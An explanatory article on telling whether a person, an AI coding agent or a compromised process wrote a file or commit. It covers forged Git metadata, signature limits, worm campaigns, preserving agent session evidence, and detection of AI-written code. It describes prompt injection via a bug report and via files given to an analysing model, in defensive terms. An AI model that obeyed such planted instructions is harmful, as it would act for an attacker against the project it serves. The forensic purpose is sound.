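# Establishing whether a person, an AI agent or a compromised process wrote a file or a code change

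## What has to be attributed, and what a change records about itself

Attribution means making a supported claim about who or what produced an artifact, such as a file, a code change or a message. It draws on the artifact's provenance, the history of how it came to exist and reached its present place. Programmers usually look for that history in Git, a version-control system that stores each change to a project with a name, a date and a message. AI agents, which are language models run in programs that let them use tools to do things like edit files and run commands, have made those records harder to interpret. An agent can change a project under the name and with the permissions of the person who started it.

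### An unexplained file

Suppose that a maintainer, looking through a project's repository (the shared store of its code and history), finds a new file called `.claude/settings.json`. Files of that name configure Claude Code, a coding agent made by the company Anthropic. Nobody on the team remembers adding it. Four explanations are live:

- A person typed it and has forgotten, or is not saying.
- An agent wrote it because somebody asked for it.
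- An agent wrote it unasked, in the course of some other task.
- A compromised process wrote it, that is, an account, tool, model or agent session that an outsider had taken over or was steering.

The last explanation is realistic. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) describes a commit, the Git term for one recorded change, that appeared on 3 June 2026 in five projects belonging to one developer. Its message described a dependency update, but the commit updated no dependencies and instead added settings files for Claude Code and three other programming tools. The author field contained "github-actions", a name normally used by automated jobs on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. SafeDep concluded that a script had made the five copies because they all appeared within 49 seconds. It suspects a stolen access token, but could not confirm whether the commits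 came from such a token or from an automated job inside the projects. A code search found 123 repositories with the same pair of agent settings files.

A routine file name doesn't show that a change is safe either. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (2026) reports that on 8 October two existing accounts pushed a file named `security-audit.yml` to hundreds of repositories, under messages such as "Add security audit workflow". The file stole credentials and did no auditing. Some of the repositories had been inactive for a decade, so a new commit would have been a clue to anyone monitoring them.

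### Four questions

"Did a person or an AI write this?" runs together four separate questions:

1. What generated the text?
2. Which session or process made the change?
3. Whose instructions lay behind it?
4. Who is responsible?

These questions can all have different answers, as an invented case shows. A project runs a coding agent every night to work through its bug reports. One night the agent reads a report in which a stranger has planted an instruction to add a settings file, an attack called prompt injection, and the agent adds the file. In the morning a maintainer skims the change and approves it. A language model generated the text, the nightly job made the change, the stranger gave the instruction, and the maintainer is responsible for the change under the project's rules. An investigator who reports only that "an AI wrote it" has correctly identified what generated the text, but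 the team still does not know which job to stop, whom to look for, or who has to put things right.

Even where no AI takes part, stolen credentials can put a real person's account on a change that the person neither wrote nor asked for. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) describes a November 2026 campaign in which an attacker used 4,837 compromised accounts to open pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project) in 61,764 repositories. Of these requests, 10,431 went to repositories that the account's holder did not own but could write to. StepSecurity researchers quoted in Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* say some of the stolen tokens came from an app that GitHub allows to "act as that user". The attacker also reversed each malicious change within a minute and deleted the logs of the job it had triggered, so often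 the only trace was a skipped number in the list of runs. An investigator may therefore know which account was used but not which process used it.

### Why an agent's work carries a person's name

*Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents as language models combined with development tools, which they use to inspect repositories, edit files, run tests and revise their changes based on the results. The surrounding program gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model outputs a request, such as opening a file, and the program carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the task is done or something stops it. An agent therefore consists of a model, the program around it, its permissions, and the instructions and files it has read, and an outsider can interfere with any of these.

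An AI agent often runs on a developer's own computer, with the developer's Git settings and access tokens. Unless someone has given the agent its own identity, Git records the developer's name and GitHub records the developer's account. *From AI Coding Agents to Engineering Provenance and Human Responsibility* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, contrasts the single name in a Git record with the chain that may lie behind it, from the person through the agent, model, tools and automated review to the person's final approval. The post cites a census by Arsham Khosravani and Audris Mockus, who identified 850,157 Claude Code commits by combining four detection methods. Searching for bot accounts alone would have found 28,154 of them, about 3.3%. The larger number still excludes any commits that all four methods missed.

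Some agents leave an authorship marker, such as a bot account or a "Co-authored-by" line, but markers are voluntary, so a change without one may still be an agent's. A study that Horikawa and colleagues cite found explicit agent identifiers in 5.0% of 6,618 pull requests that a widely used research dataset labels as human.

### The parts of a commit

Stripped of the display that a website puts around it, a commit is a short piece of text. An invented one might look like this:

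```
tree 7c1e04…
parent b93fa2…
author Petra Lang <petra@example.org> 1780565400 +0000
committer Petra Lang <petra@example.org> 1780565400 +0000

Add editor settings
```

The first line points to a snapshot of all the project's files, and the second to the previous commit. The author is the person credited with the change, and the committer is whoever entered it into the repository. The two differ when, for example, a maintainer applies someone else's patch. The long numbers are times in seconds since the start of 1970, here the morning of 4 June 2026. The commit message comes last.

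Git files each commit under a hash, a string of 40 digits and letters computed from the commit's content. Git's handbook explains that the software puts a short header (the object's type and size) in front of the content and runs both through a standard function, SHA-1. Changing one letter of the commit message changes the hash. Because every commit contains its parent's hash, altering an old commit also changes the hash of every later one, as Santilli points out for timestamps in particular. Someone who noted a hash last week can therefore check that nobody has since edited that commit or the history before it. The hash does not help establish whether the name and date were true when Git first stored them.

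False names are easy to enter. The Git manual lists options that override the author and the author's date, and environment variables that set the name, email address and date for both author and committer. Another option copies the message, author and timestamp from an existing commit. The manual adds that the name "has no effect on authentication". A server decides whether to accept a change by checking the credentials presented, and the commit may name somebody else.

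Attackers use this freedom to forge names and dates. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* describes how someone preparing an attack on the security scanner Trivy in early 2026 forged one commit in the name of the chief executive of the software company Vercel and another in the name of a real Trivy maintainer, both with plausible technical messages. A researcher's timeline of the attack at ramimac.me (2026) lists another commit that used a contributor's name and a false date of 15 January. It is not known when that commit reached the server, and commits have no field that records this. In one repository that SafeDep examined, an attacker backdated a June 2026 change to March 2020.

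The name on malicious code may belong to someone the attacker wants to frame. TechRadar's *GitHub projects are being targeted with malicious action* describes a 2024 attempt to slip code into an AI company's project. The accounts involved and a web address in the code all pointed to one security researcher, who denied any part in it and blamed an impersonator. TechRadar found a smear plausible because anyone can open an account in another person's name and the address served no working malware.

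### What a signature adds

A digital signature is the one optional part of a commit that an outsider cannot simply type in. The signer uses a private key to produce a code that is valid only for the commit's exact content, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that someone or something with access to the private key approved that commit. GitHub shows a "Verified" badge when the check succeeds.

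GitHub's "Verified" badge does not prove who wrote a commit. The signer may not be the author, and GitHub's *About commit signature verification* warns that when they differ, the signature does not guarantee the author's consent. The signer may not be a person either, since bots can sign commits and GitHub itself signs changes that people make through its website. GitHub also stores the result of the first successful check and does not revise it if the owner later revokes the key, so a commit signed with a stolen key can stay "Verified" after the theft is discovered.

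*The Worm That Signed Its Commits "Claude"* (Aguirre, 2026) describes malware from August 2026 that exploited this gap. According to this account, which comes from a single security vendor, the malware's commits carried an address in the name of Anthropic's model Claude. They also had a valid GitHub signature, because the malware created them through a GitHub interface that signs commits automatically. Aguirre takes the signature badge as proof that GitHub's interface made the commit, but not that a person intended it. The cryptography worked correctly, but it verified only the key, and readers took it as confirming which person or AI model was responsible.

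A missing signature is weak evidence too. By default, GitHub displays no status for unsigned commits, according to GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits*, so they attract no attention. One of GitHub's merge methods rewrites commits and cannot sign them on the committer's behalf, so legitimate work that was signed can arrive unsigned. The "Signed-off-by" line in many commit messages is plain text in which the committer typically vouches for having the right to submit the work, not a cryptographic signature.

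### Mixed authorship

A change often has several authors, though the discussion so far has treated it as having one. A developer may ask an agent for a function, keep half of it and rewrite the rest. Or a person may write a file that an agent later reformats, touching every line without changing what the program does. In one study that Horikawa and colleagues cite, 45.1% of merged pull requests from Claude Code had undergone further changes, including bug fixes and adjustments to fit the project's conventions.

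Git blurs such histories further. Its "amend" command replaces the latest commit with a corrected version and keeps the original author's name by default, so a person's name can end up on an agent's revision, or the reverse. Projects also "squash" a series of commits into one before merging, which removes the boundary between the human's steps and the agent's. A careful attribution is therefore narrower than a file or a commit, such as "a model generated the first version of this function, and a named developer later changed these lines."

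Horikawa and colleagues reproduce a dispute that is partly about this. The maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, judging it probably AI-generated. Its commits carried no agent marker. The contributor replied that AI tools had only provided autocompletion. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but their agreement adds no evidence about how the code was written. The two accounts may be partly compatible, because autocompletion also generates text, and a contributor who accepted a lot of it could sincerely claim the work as their own.

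### Evidence as a shift in the odds

The size of that pull request made the maintainer's explanation more probable but didn't prove it, and most attribution evidence is like this. An investigator can partly calculate how much weight to give such evidence. Horikawa and colleagues provide figures for this calculation. They gathered 7.8 million commits from public repositories, removed the agents' markers, and tested how well statistical detectors could still identify the agents' work.

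The base rate is the share of all items that truly belong to the class sought, before anyone applies a test. In their main test it was 0.059, so that 59 of every 1,000 commits came from agents. Precision is the share of flagged items that the detector has flagged correctly. The most precise detector in that test reached 0.332 and caught about half of the agents' commits. Out of 1,000 commits it would flag roughly 88, of which 29 would be agents' and 59 people's. (The true figure may be somewhat better, since "human" in this dataset means only that no recognised marker was present.)

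The same detector had a ROC AUC of 0.859, which is the chance that it gives a random agent commit a higher score than a random human one. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC looks much better than the precision of one third because, unlike precision, it doesn't depend on how rare agent commits are.

These numbers can be applied to a single commit using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. This detector flags about 50% of agent commits and about 6% of human ones (calculated from the published figures), a ratio of roughly 8. Before the flag, the odds that a given commit was an agent's were 59 to 941, or about 1 to 16. Multiplying by 8 gives odds of about 1 to 2, a probability of one third, which matches the detector's precision. In a project where agents make half of all commits, the same flag would raise the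 odds from even to 8 to 1, if it worked equally well there.

The same reasoning applies where nobody has measured the ratio. A script is far more likely than a person typing to produce five matching commits in 49 seconds, so SafeDep's timing evidence all but rules out a person typing as the explanation for the June files. It is much less useful for distinguishing an authorised automated job from a script using a stolen token, because either could work at that speed. Investigators can multiply the ratios of several findings only when the findings are independent. The author, date and message of an unsigned commit are hardly independent, since whoever ran the command could have chosen all three.

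## How to preserve an unexplained file or change before its origin is known

Investigators have to preserve an unexplained file before they know what wrote it. A developer's ordinary reactions, such as opening the file, deleting it or restarting the agent, can destroy the evidence. Three older guides explain how to avoid this. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), written for system administrators, puts collecting evidence before analysing it. *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006), written for US federal agencies, also recommends preserving evidence when it is unclear whether it will matter. ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard from 2012, covers the same early stages.

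For a single file or commit, the order of work is roughly this:

1. Keep people and programs from running or loading the file, because that may set off whatever it contains.
2. If an agent session is still open, save it, since it could end at any moment.
3. Write down where and when the file turned up, with its timestamps, before copying can change them.
4. Copy the file and compute a hash of the original and the copy, so that anyone can later check that they match.
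5. Log everyone who handles the copies, to answer any later claim of tampering.
6. Analyse a copy and leave the original alone.

### Why loading the file is risky

A configuration file can be dangerous even though it is only text, because other programs act on that text. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an intrusion began that July at the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. A malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines by two routes, one of them a template planted in the dataset's configuration. The code ran when the company's systems processed the dataset, so nobody had to start a suspicious program.

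An investigator who starts a coding agent in the folder to ask what the strange file does may also trigger the file. A settings file like the one in the opening example can name commands that the agent's program runs when a session starts, and other files feed instructions to the model. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, by comparing images of its disk before and after each action. They found that OpenClaw builds the model's standing instructions partly from text files in its workspace, including a memory file, so anyone who can edit those files can influence the next session.

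It is safer to pause any scheduled agents and automated jobs on the project, then read the file in a plain-text viewer on a machine that holds no credentials. For a commit, the command `git clone --mirror` copies the history without unpacking the project's files, so an editor or agent has nothing to load. A clone omits the reflog, Git's local list of where each branch recently pointed, so if the change may have originated on one of the team's own machines, the investigator should copy the whole repository folder from that machine, including the hidden `.git` directory.

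### Copies, hashes and the custody log

ISO/IEC 27037 distinguishes collection (taking the device) from acquisition (copying the data). When an agent runs on a cloud provider's servers, usually only acquisition is possible.

How complete the copy should be depends on the stakes. A logical backup contains the files that the system lists, while a bit-stream image copies the whole storage medium, including space where deleted files may survive. Kent and colleagues recommend an image if the case may lead to prosecution or disciplinary action, but they see no need to take down a server that hundreds of people use just to collect one user's files. Deleted files can matter in agent cases because agents delete files as part of their normal work. OpenClaw's agent, for example, deletes one of its own instruction files after its first setup.

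Brezinski and Killalea warn against programs such as `tar` that change the access time of every file they read. They also advise recording how far the machine's clock is from the correct time. This offset helps investigators compare timestamps from two machines, for instance to see whether an agent's session was open on one when the file appeared on the other.

Kent and colleagues recommend hashing the original before copying it, then hashing the copy, then hashing the original again. If all three hashes match, the copy is exact and copying left the original unchanged. The analyst then keeps a master copy and works on a second one. Their guide recommends SHA-1, which Git uses for commit hashes, though it also advises agencies in a footnote to plan a move to stronger functions by 2010. Researchers have since produced different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so SHA-256 is the better choice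 today, even for a commit that already has a Git hash. The investigator should store the hashes apart from the files, because someone who could alter both could hide a change. As with a Git hash, a match does not show anything about the file's earlier history.

An invented custody log for the settings file might begin like this:

```
Item     1: .claude/settings.json, 412 bytes
Found    2026-06-04 09:20 UTC by R. Osei, shared build server
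State    modified 2026-06-03 22:14 UTC; server clock 40 s fast
SHA-256  9f3c07…  original before copying, copy, original after
Moved    09:52 UTC, R. Osei to M. Brandt, encrypted drive 3
Opened   10:15 UTC, M. Brandt, working copy, plain-text viewer
```

Kent and colleagues suggest making one person on the scene solely responsible for labelling items and recording every action. This should not be the person named on the commit, who may have written the change or been impersonated.

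### What disappears first

Brezinski and Killalea list the data on a typical computer in the order it is lost, from the processor's registers and memory through temporary files and the disk to archive media. Their list predates AI agents, and Fortuna (2026) writes in *When the AI lies to its own logs* that incident playbooks rarely define what to preserve from an agent's memory, prompts and tool calls. The playbook AI Investigations (2026) does define this, though it has no named author and is only at version 0.1. It recommends preserving the live session first because the session is lost when the process ends.

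A live session holds the context window, which is everything the model receives before producing its next output: instructions, conversation, files it has read and tool results. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw does not store the context window as the model received it. Its session transcript preserves the conversation and tool calls, but an investigator cannot be sure which memory files and tool descriptions the model also had at a given moment. In long sessions, OpenClaw replaces older material with a summary. It is therefore a mistake to question the agent before saving the session, because each new exchange changes the context and may push out relevant material.

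The other traces can also be lost, some sooner than others. Gruber and Hilgert found the OpenClaw details below in one version from February 2026, and other agents will differ.

| Evidence | How it gets lost | How to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Live session | The process ends, or further conversation displaces it | Export it; capture the screen and the full terminal history |
| OpenClaw's list of tasks handed to subagents (helper agents) | The program may remove entries on completion, or 60 minutes after creation by default | Copy it at once |
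| OpenClaw's runtime logs | On starting, the program deletes logs more than 24 hours old | Copy them before restarting anything |
| Session transcripts | A user or a scheduled clean-up deletes them | Copy them and suspend the clean-up; OpenClaw only renames deleted ones |
| Records at the model's provider | The provider's retention period runs out | Ask the provider to preserve them |

Restarting the agent to see whether it does the same thing again can easily destroy its logs. It is also a poor test, because a second run that leaves different traces does not rule out the agent as the source of the original ones. When Gruber and Hilgert repeated a request for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks instead.

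Investigators should keep both the logs and the transcript even where they overlap, because a tool call that appears in OpenClaw's logs but not in its transcript may mean that someone has edited the transcript. Records outside the machine are harder to tamper with. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave, notes that a provider's usage and billing logs may be the only evidence when investigators cannot reach the model.

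Tools for this work have begun to appear. AgentDFIR, an open-source program, collects traces from Claude Code and several other coding agents, and Gruber and Hilgert have published an extraction tool for OpenClaw. A team should try such a tool before an incident, because Brezinski and Killalea say investigators should be prepared to testify to the reliability of their tools.

### Stopping the harm without losing the evidence

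If an agent is still pushing malicious commits, ending its process stops them but loses the session. Brezinski and Killalea advise against shutting a machine down until evidence collection is complete. They also warn that even disconnecting it from the network can trigger a program that wipes the evidence. Kent and colleagues leave more to judgement, saying that the response should reduce the risk sufficiently while preserving the evidence "whenever possible".

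AI Investigations suggests freezing the process instead of killing it. On Linux and macOS, a stop signal halts the program but leaves its memory in place. If someone has to kill the process, the playbook calls for taking a photograph or screenshot first and recording the time and who made the decision. Asking the agent to stop is worth doing once, on the record, because its response is evidence, but nobody should rely on the agent to comply. Freezing one process doesn't stop anything else the agent has started, so the playbook's next step is a search for scheduled tasks, subagents, cloud deployments and new accounts or keys the agent may have created.

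Revoking the agent's access tokens is often a better first step than touching the machine, because it cuts off the agent's access and leaves the session intact. It may alert an attacker, but that risk is usually worth taking if code is already reaching users. If a settings file has sat unnoticed for days, the team can normally finish copying before it removes anything, once automated jobs are on hold.

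Good logging makes it easier to choose between preserving a compromised machine and rebuilding it. Kent and colleagues recommend sending copies of logs to a central server, where an intruder on the original machine cannot alter them. The team can then rebuild that machine without losing its logged history. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials, and its analysts still had a log of more than 17,000 attacker events.

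### Using a model to read the evidence

A log of that size is slow to read by hand, so Hugging Face used AI agents to read it. Its analysts first tried leading commercial models over the internet. Their requests contained large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The analysts switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own machines.

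Hugging Face says the analysis then took hours, where such work usually takes days. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials that the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Running the model in-house also kept the credentials referenced in the log inside the company. Hugging Face did not yet know which model had driven the attack; OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents later. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own hardware before an incident.

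Running a model in-house does not protect the analysis from prompt injection. An attacker's file may contain instructions for any model that reads it to ignore a certain entry or report the file as safe. If the model can run commands, the instructions may also tell it to run some. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, includes sample playbooks for prompt injection and for attacks that plant instructions in an agent's memory. An analysing model can be a target of both, so it should work on a copy, without network access, credentials or the ability to change files, and in a session whose memory will not be reused.

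The model's conclusions need checking like any other analysis. Brezinski and Killalea ask for methods that outside experts can reproduce, which is difficult when the same prompt can produce different answers. As a workable substitute, investigators can save the model's version, prompts and outputs, and require each finding to cite log entries that a person can look up.

### When an agent finds the file

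An AI agent working on another task in the repository may be the first to notice an unexplained file. There appears to be no established guidance on what it should do. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, a presentation from the US standards agency NIST, Nelson (2026) notes that the agency's current incident-response guidance does not assume that defenders use AI. In May 2026 Nelson was still asking which incidents would justify an update. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025), from the software-security organisation OWASP, is written for human security practitioners.

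In the meantime, an operator can adapt the rules for people to cover agents. The agent should leave the file where it is, neither run it nor follow any instructions in it, and report its location, hash and time of discovery to a person. The main danger is that an agent with a task to finish may delete or overwrite a file that seems to be in the way.

The agent's account of the file's origin is weak evidence. A new session starts without the context of earlier ones, except what the memory files carry over, so the agent may have written the file last week and have no record of it. The agent can report that the current session contains no record of creating the file, but it can't conclude from this that it did not create the file, so someone should check the older transcripts.

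### What a court asks of digital records

Most unexplained files never reach a court, but investigators can't know at first which ones will. In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering an item to produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party claims it is. A witness can meet this modest threshold by describing how the file was found and who has held it since, or by showing that the system that produced a record gives accurate results.

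Two provisions in force since December 2017 can let the party avoid calling that witness. Rule 902(13) allows a qualified person to certify in writing that an electronic process or system generated a record and produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) allows the same for data copied from a device or file if a process of digital identification authenticates the copy. The rulemakers' note gives matching hash values as the usual method, so the certification can rely on the hashes in the custody log. The party must give the other side notice and a chance to inspect the record.

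Neither certificate shows who wrote the file. The note to Rule 902(13) gives the example of a web page containing a defamatory statement. Even if a certificate establishes that the page is authentic, the defendant can still object that somebody else put the statement there. Similarly, a certificate could establish that `settings.json` is an exact copy of the file on the build server without showing whether a developer, an agent or an intruder created it.

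Proposed Rule 707 would cover machine output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. A program's estimate that a model wrote a certain commit would probably qualify. If a party offered such output without an expert witness, the court could admit it only if it met Rule 702's standards for expert testimony, which include sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. The rule is not in force and, under the ordinary rulemaking timetable, could not take effect before December 2027.

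## The view that the artifact itself shows what wrote it

Investigators who have a reliable copy of an artifact can study its content. Any author, human or machine, has to make choices that the task leaves open, such as what to call a variable or how much to write in a commit message. People who favour attribution from content argue that these choices form a pattern that identifies the author.

Supporters of this view mainly argue that the method needs no cooperation. Someone who wants to hide can put a false name on a commit or leave out an authorship marker, and an operator may never have kept the session transcripts, but the text remains. An analyst can read it years later, even if someone has copied it out of its project and lost the history. Unlike a watermark (a hidden signal planted in a model's output), the method doesn't require help from the model's developer. The programme for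 a 2014 talk at the congress of the CCC, a German hackers' association, lists uses for authorship analysis of code: proving authorship in court, finding a criminal from source code left on an infected system, and settling copyright and plagiarism disputes. According to the programme, programmers can disguise the names in their code but not its structure.

### Code stylometry

Stylometry means inferring authorship from measurable habits of writing or coding. These two invented functions do the same job, returning a number unchanged unless it is negative, in which case they return zero:

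```
int floor_at_zero(int x) {
    if (x < 0) return 0;
    return x;
}

int floorAtZero(int value)
{
  return value < 0 ? 0 : value;
}
```

The two pieces of code differ in layout (brace position and indentation depth), in names, and in structure (one uses an early return, the other a single expression). An automatic formatter would remove the differences in layout and a search-and-replace would remove the differences in names, but neither would remove the difference in structure.

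Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015), in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, measured all three. Their method has four steps:

1. A parser turns each function into an abstract syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of the code nest inside one another. The parser they chose tolerates incomplete code, so the method also works on fragments.
2. A program computes the features of each file, such as the proportion of tabs, the frequency of each word, and how often one kind of tree node sits directly under another. With 250 authors this gave close to 120,000 features.
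3. A selection step keeps the informative ones. Of the 928 most important features, 44% came from the syntax trees and only 1% from layout. The rest concerned vocabulary and simple counts.
4. A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote, learns from files by known authors and then names the likeliest author of a new file.

The researchers tested this on C++ programs from Google Code Jam, an annual programming competition. Contestants solve the same problems, so a classifier can't succeed just by recognising the topic. With eight training files per person, averaging 70 lines each, the classifier identified the right programmer among 250 candidates 98% of the time, compared with 0.4% for guessing. For 1,600 candidates, the body of the paper reports 92.83% accuracy and the abstract reports 94%. Accuracy was higher for more skilled programmers and for solutions to harder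 problems.

These figures come from closed-world tests, in which the true author is always among the candidates. If an outsider wrote the unexplained `settings.json`, a classifier trained only on the team's members would still attribute it to one of them. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues recognise this and treat tracing malware authors as a harder, open-world problem. They also describe authorship verification, which tests only whether the claimed programmer wrote the code. The analyst trains a classifier on that person's earlier work and on code by unrelated programmers, then runs it on the disputed code. Their example is an employee of a US company who had secretly outsourced her job to programmers in China. Verification could have shown that she had not written the recent code, but not who had.

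Some of a programmer's style survives when a program is compiled into machine instructions. *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (2015) explains that compiling removes variable names and may rearrange the program's structure. The programme for a 2015 talk at the CCC congress reports 65% accuracy in identifying which of 100 candidates wrote a compiled program. This is well below the results for source code but far above the 1% expected from guessing.

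All of this work assumes that each person has stable habits that differ from other people's. Coding agents weaken that assumption, because many people now submit code that the same few models wrote. More recent methods therefore look for the habits of models.

### Token probabilities

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and usually picks one of the likelier ones. Text from a model therefore tends to be more predictable than text from a person. To measure this, a detector runs the finished text through a scoring model, records the probability of each token given everything before it, and combines the probabilities into a single number called perplexity:

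```
perplexity = (p1 × p2 × … × pN)^(-1/N)
```

Suppose that a line has four tokens with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. Its perplexity is about 1.6. If the second and fourth tokens were rarer, with probabilities of 0.05 each, the perplexity would be 5. A low perplexity suggests that a model wrote the text. Some detectors also measure burstiness, which is how much the predictability varies across the text, because human writing tends to vary more.

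The principle can also identify individual writers. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained small models from scratch, each on the works of a single author. Each model predicted unseen prose by its own author more accurately than prose by others.

Code is harder to attribute than prose because the programming language dictates so much of it. After `for (int i = 0; i <` there are few sensible continuations, whoever is writing, so low perplexity is weaker evidence of AI authorship in code than in prose. Most of the signal has to come from names, comments and other parts that the writer can choose freely. Settings files are especially hard to attribute because they are short and consist largely of option names that the program requires. The method has still had some success on ordinary code. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*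 (Ghaleb, 2026) cites a study by Tian and colleagues that used perplexity and burstiness to distinguish ChatGPT's code from human code with 93% accuracy.

### Trained classifiers

Developers can train a classifier to detect machine-written code without first working out how it differs from human code. They take a model pretrained on large amounts of code and adjust it on many examples labelled "human" or "machine" until its answers match the labels. Researchers usually report the result as an F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of true cases that the classifier finds). Macro F1 gives every class equal weight, however rare, while weighted F1 gives larger classes more weight.

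The broadest recent comparison on code is SemEval-2026 Task 13, a competition in which research teams worked on the same data. *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Skurla, Macko and Simko, 2026) describes its three parts as telling machine-written code from human-written code, naming the family of models that wrote it, and handling code that is mixed or disguised. For the first part, *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) reports that the 500,000 training samples were solutions to algorithmic problems, about 457,000 of them in Python and the rest in C++ and Java. The test set added five other languages, along with code from research and production software.

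On data that resembled the training set, the best results were almost perfect. *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.994, with 601 errors in 100,000 samples. The hardest code to detect came from IBM's Granite models. Code from base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, was often harder to detect than code from their instruction-trained versions, possibly because instruction training makes code more uniform.

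Classifiers that detect AI-generated code scored lower on unfamiliar code. In *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Chauhan and Nur (2026) tried to prevent this by training their classifier to give the same answer when the names in a snippet changed, so that it would not depend on the vocabulary of particular models. Its score still fell from 0.993 on validation data to 0.845 on the test set. That may not be the best score in the competition, since Skurla and colleagues report that the leading systems beat theirs by a significant margin. *Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Code Models for AI-Generated Code Detection* (2026) reports error rates that varied by language and model. One model misclassified 14% of C++ and Java samples and 20% of samples in JavaScript, a language absent from its training data, while another misclassified 38% of the JavaScript samples.

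Identifying which model wrote a piece of code is possible under favourable conditions. Bisztray, Cherif and colleagues (2026), in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, trained a classifier on C programs written by language models. It chose correctly among five models 95.40% of the time, and between the closely related GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o 97.56% of the time. In the model-naming part of the SemEval task, 88.4% of the training data was human code. Chauhan and Nur's standard training method reached 88.4% accuracy on that part but a macro F1 of only 0.086. A program that always answered "human" would score almost the same, so the classifier was useless for naming models despite its high accuracy.

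### Fingerprinting agents by their pull requests

Analysts can examine a coding agent's commit messages, its pull request descriptions and how it divides a change into commits and files, as well as its code. Ghaleb's January 2026 study used this evidence to identify which of five agents had produced a pull request.

Ghaleb measured 53 features of 33,580 pull requests by OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The features included the length of commit messages, the number of links in the description, the spread of changes across files and the density of comments in the code. Removing features that largely duplicated others left 41. Ghaleb then trained a classifier built from decision trees on four fifths of the data and used it to predict which agent wrote each pull request in the other fifth, repeating this with a different fifth each time until every pull request had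 a prediction.

The classifier reached a weighted F1 of 97.2%, but that average depends heavily on Codex, which was the easiest agent to recognise and accounted for 64.9% of the pull requests. The unweighted average of the five published scores is about 89%. Claude Code had only 458 pull requests. The classifier correctly identified 57% of them and attributed another 137 to Devin. Of the pull requests it attributed to Claude Code, 82% were Claude Code's.

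Every pull request in the study came from an agent, so the classifier had no human class. It would assign a pull request that a person wrote unaided to one of the five agents, which matters more for an investigation than the low recall. Ghaleb suggests that maintainers could use such models to flag undisclosed AI work, but the experiment did not test this.

The most informative features described commit messages. The share of commits with a multi-line message contributed 44.7% of the classifier's total feature importance, while features of the code itself ranked much lower. Earlier studies of human programmers had found that code style was the stronger clue.

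### AgenTag and unfamiliar agents

*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) returned to the same data in August and found that authorship markers distort such features. A marker such as a "Co-authored-by" line adds a line to the commit message, so a program that counts lines classifies a one-line message with a marker as multi-line and records the marker as a habit of style. Removing the markers lowered the average share of multi-line messages from 84% to 28% for Devin and from 55% to 2% for Copilot.

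The January study also ranked features by importance without showing whether high or low values pointed to a given agent. It concluded that Codex stood out for detailed, multi-line commit messages. But the August analysis found that Codex stands out for brevity, with a median message of 35 characters, and that Claude Code writes the most structured messages.

AgenTag removes the markers first, along with links to the tools, standard template text and any mention of an agent's name. It then works as follows:

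1. A language model converts the pull request's title, description and commit messages into vectors, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. AgenTag can add the 41 measured features and a vector for the code.
2. A small neural network learns to rearrange these vectors so that pull requests by the same agent lie close together and those by different agents lie far apart.
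3. The average position of each agent's pull requests becomes that agent's reference point.
4. A new pull request goes to the agent with the nearest reference point, or counts as the work of an unknown agent if none is near enough.

The last step lets AgenTag handle an agent it was not trained on. To enrol a new agent, someone supplies ten of its pull requests and the program averages their positions, without retraining the neural network.

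Ghaleb tested how AgenTag handles unknown agents by training it on four agents and treating the fifth as new, with each of the five left out in turn. AgenTag separated known from unknown agents with an average ROC AUC of 0.837. After it enrolled the fifth agent from ten examples, its macro F1 across all five was 0.674, compared with 0.840 when it was trained on all of them. For the newly enrolled agent alone, the F1 was 0.551. Ghaleb says that detecting unknown agents supports "triage rather than adjudication", meaning that it can help select pull requests for a closer look but should not be used to decide who wrote them.

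AgenTag also supplied the missing human class by adding pull requests from a set labelled as human. The table gives F1 scores from samples that Ghaleb balanced between the classes as far as possible, given that some agents had fewer pull requests.

| Evidence used | Which of five agents? | Agent or person? |
|---|---|---|
| Title and description | 0.825 | 0.85 |
| Title, description and commit messages | 0.890 | 0.88 |
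| All text plus measured features | 0.909 | 0.89 |
| Code alone | 0.589 | 0.65 |

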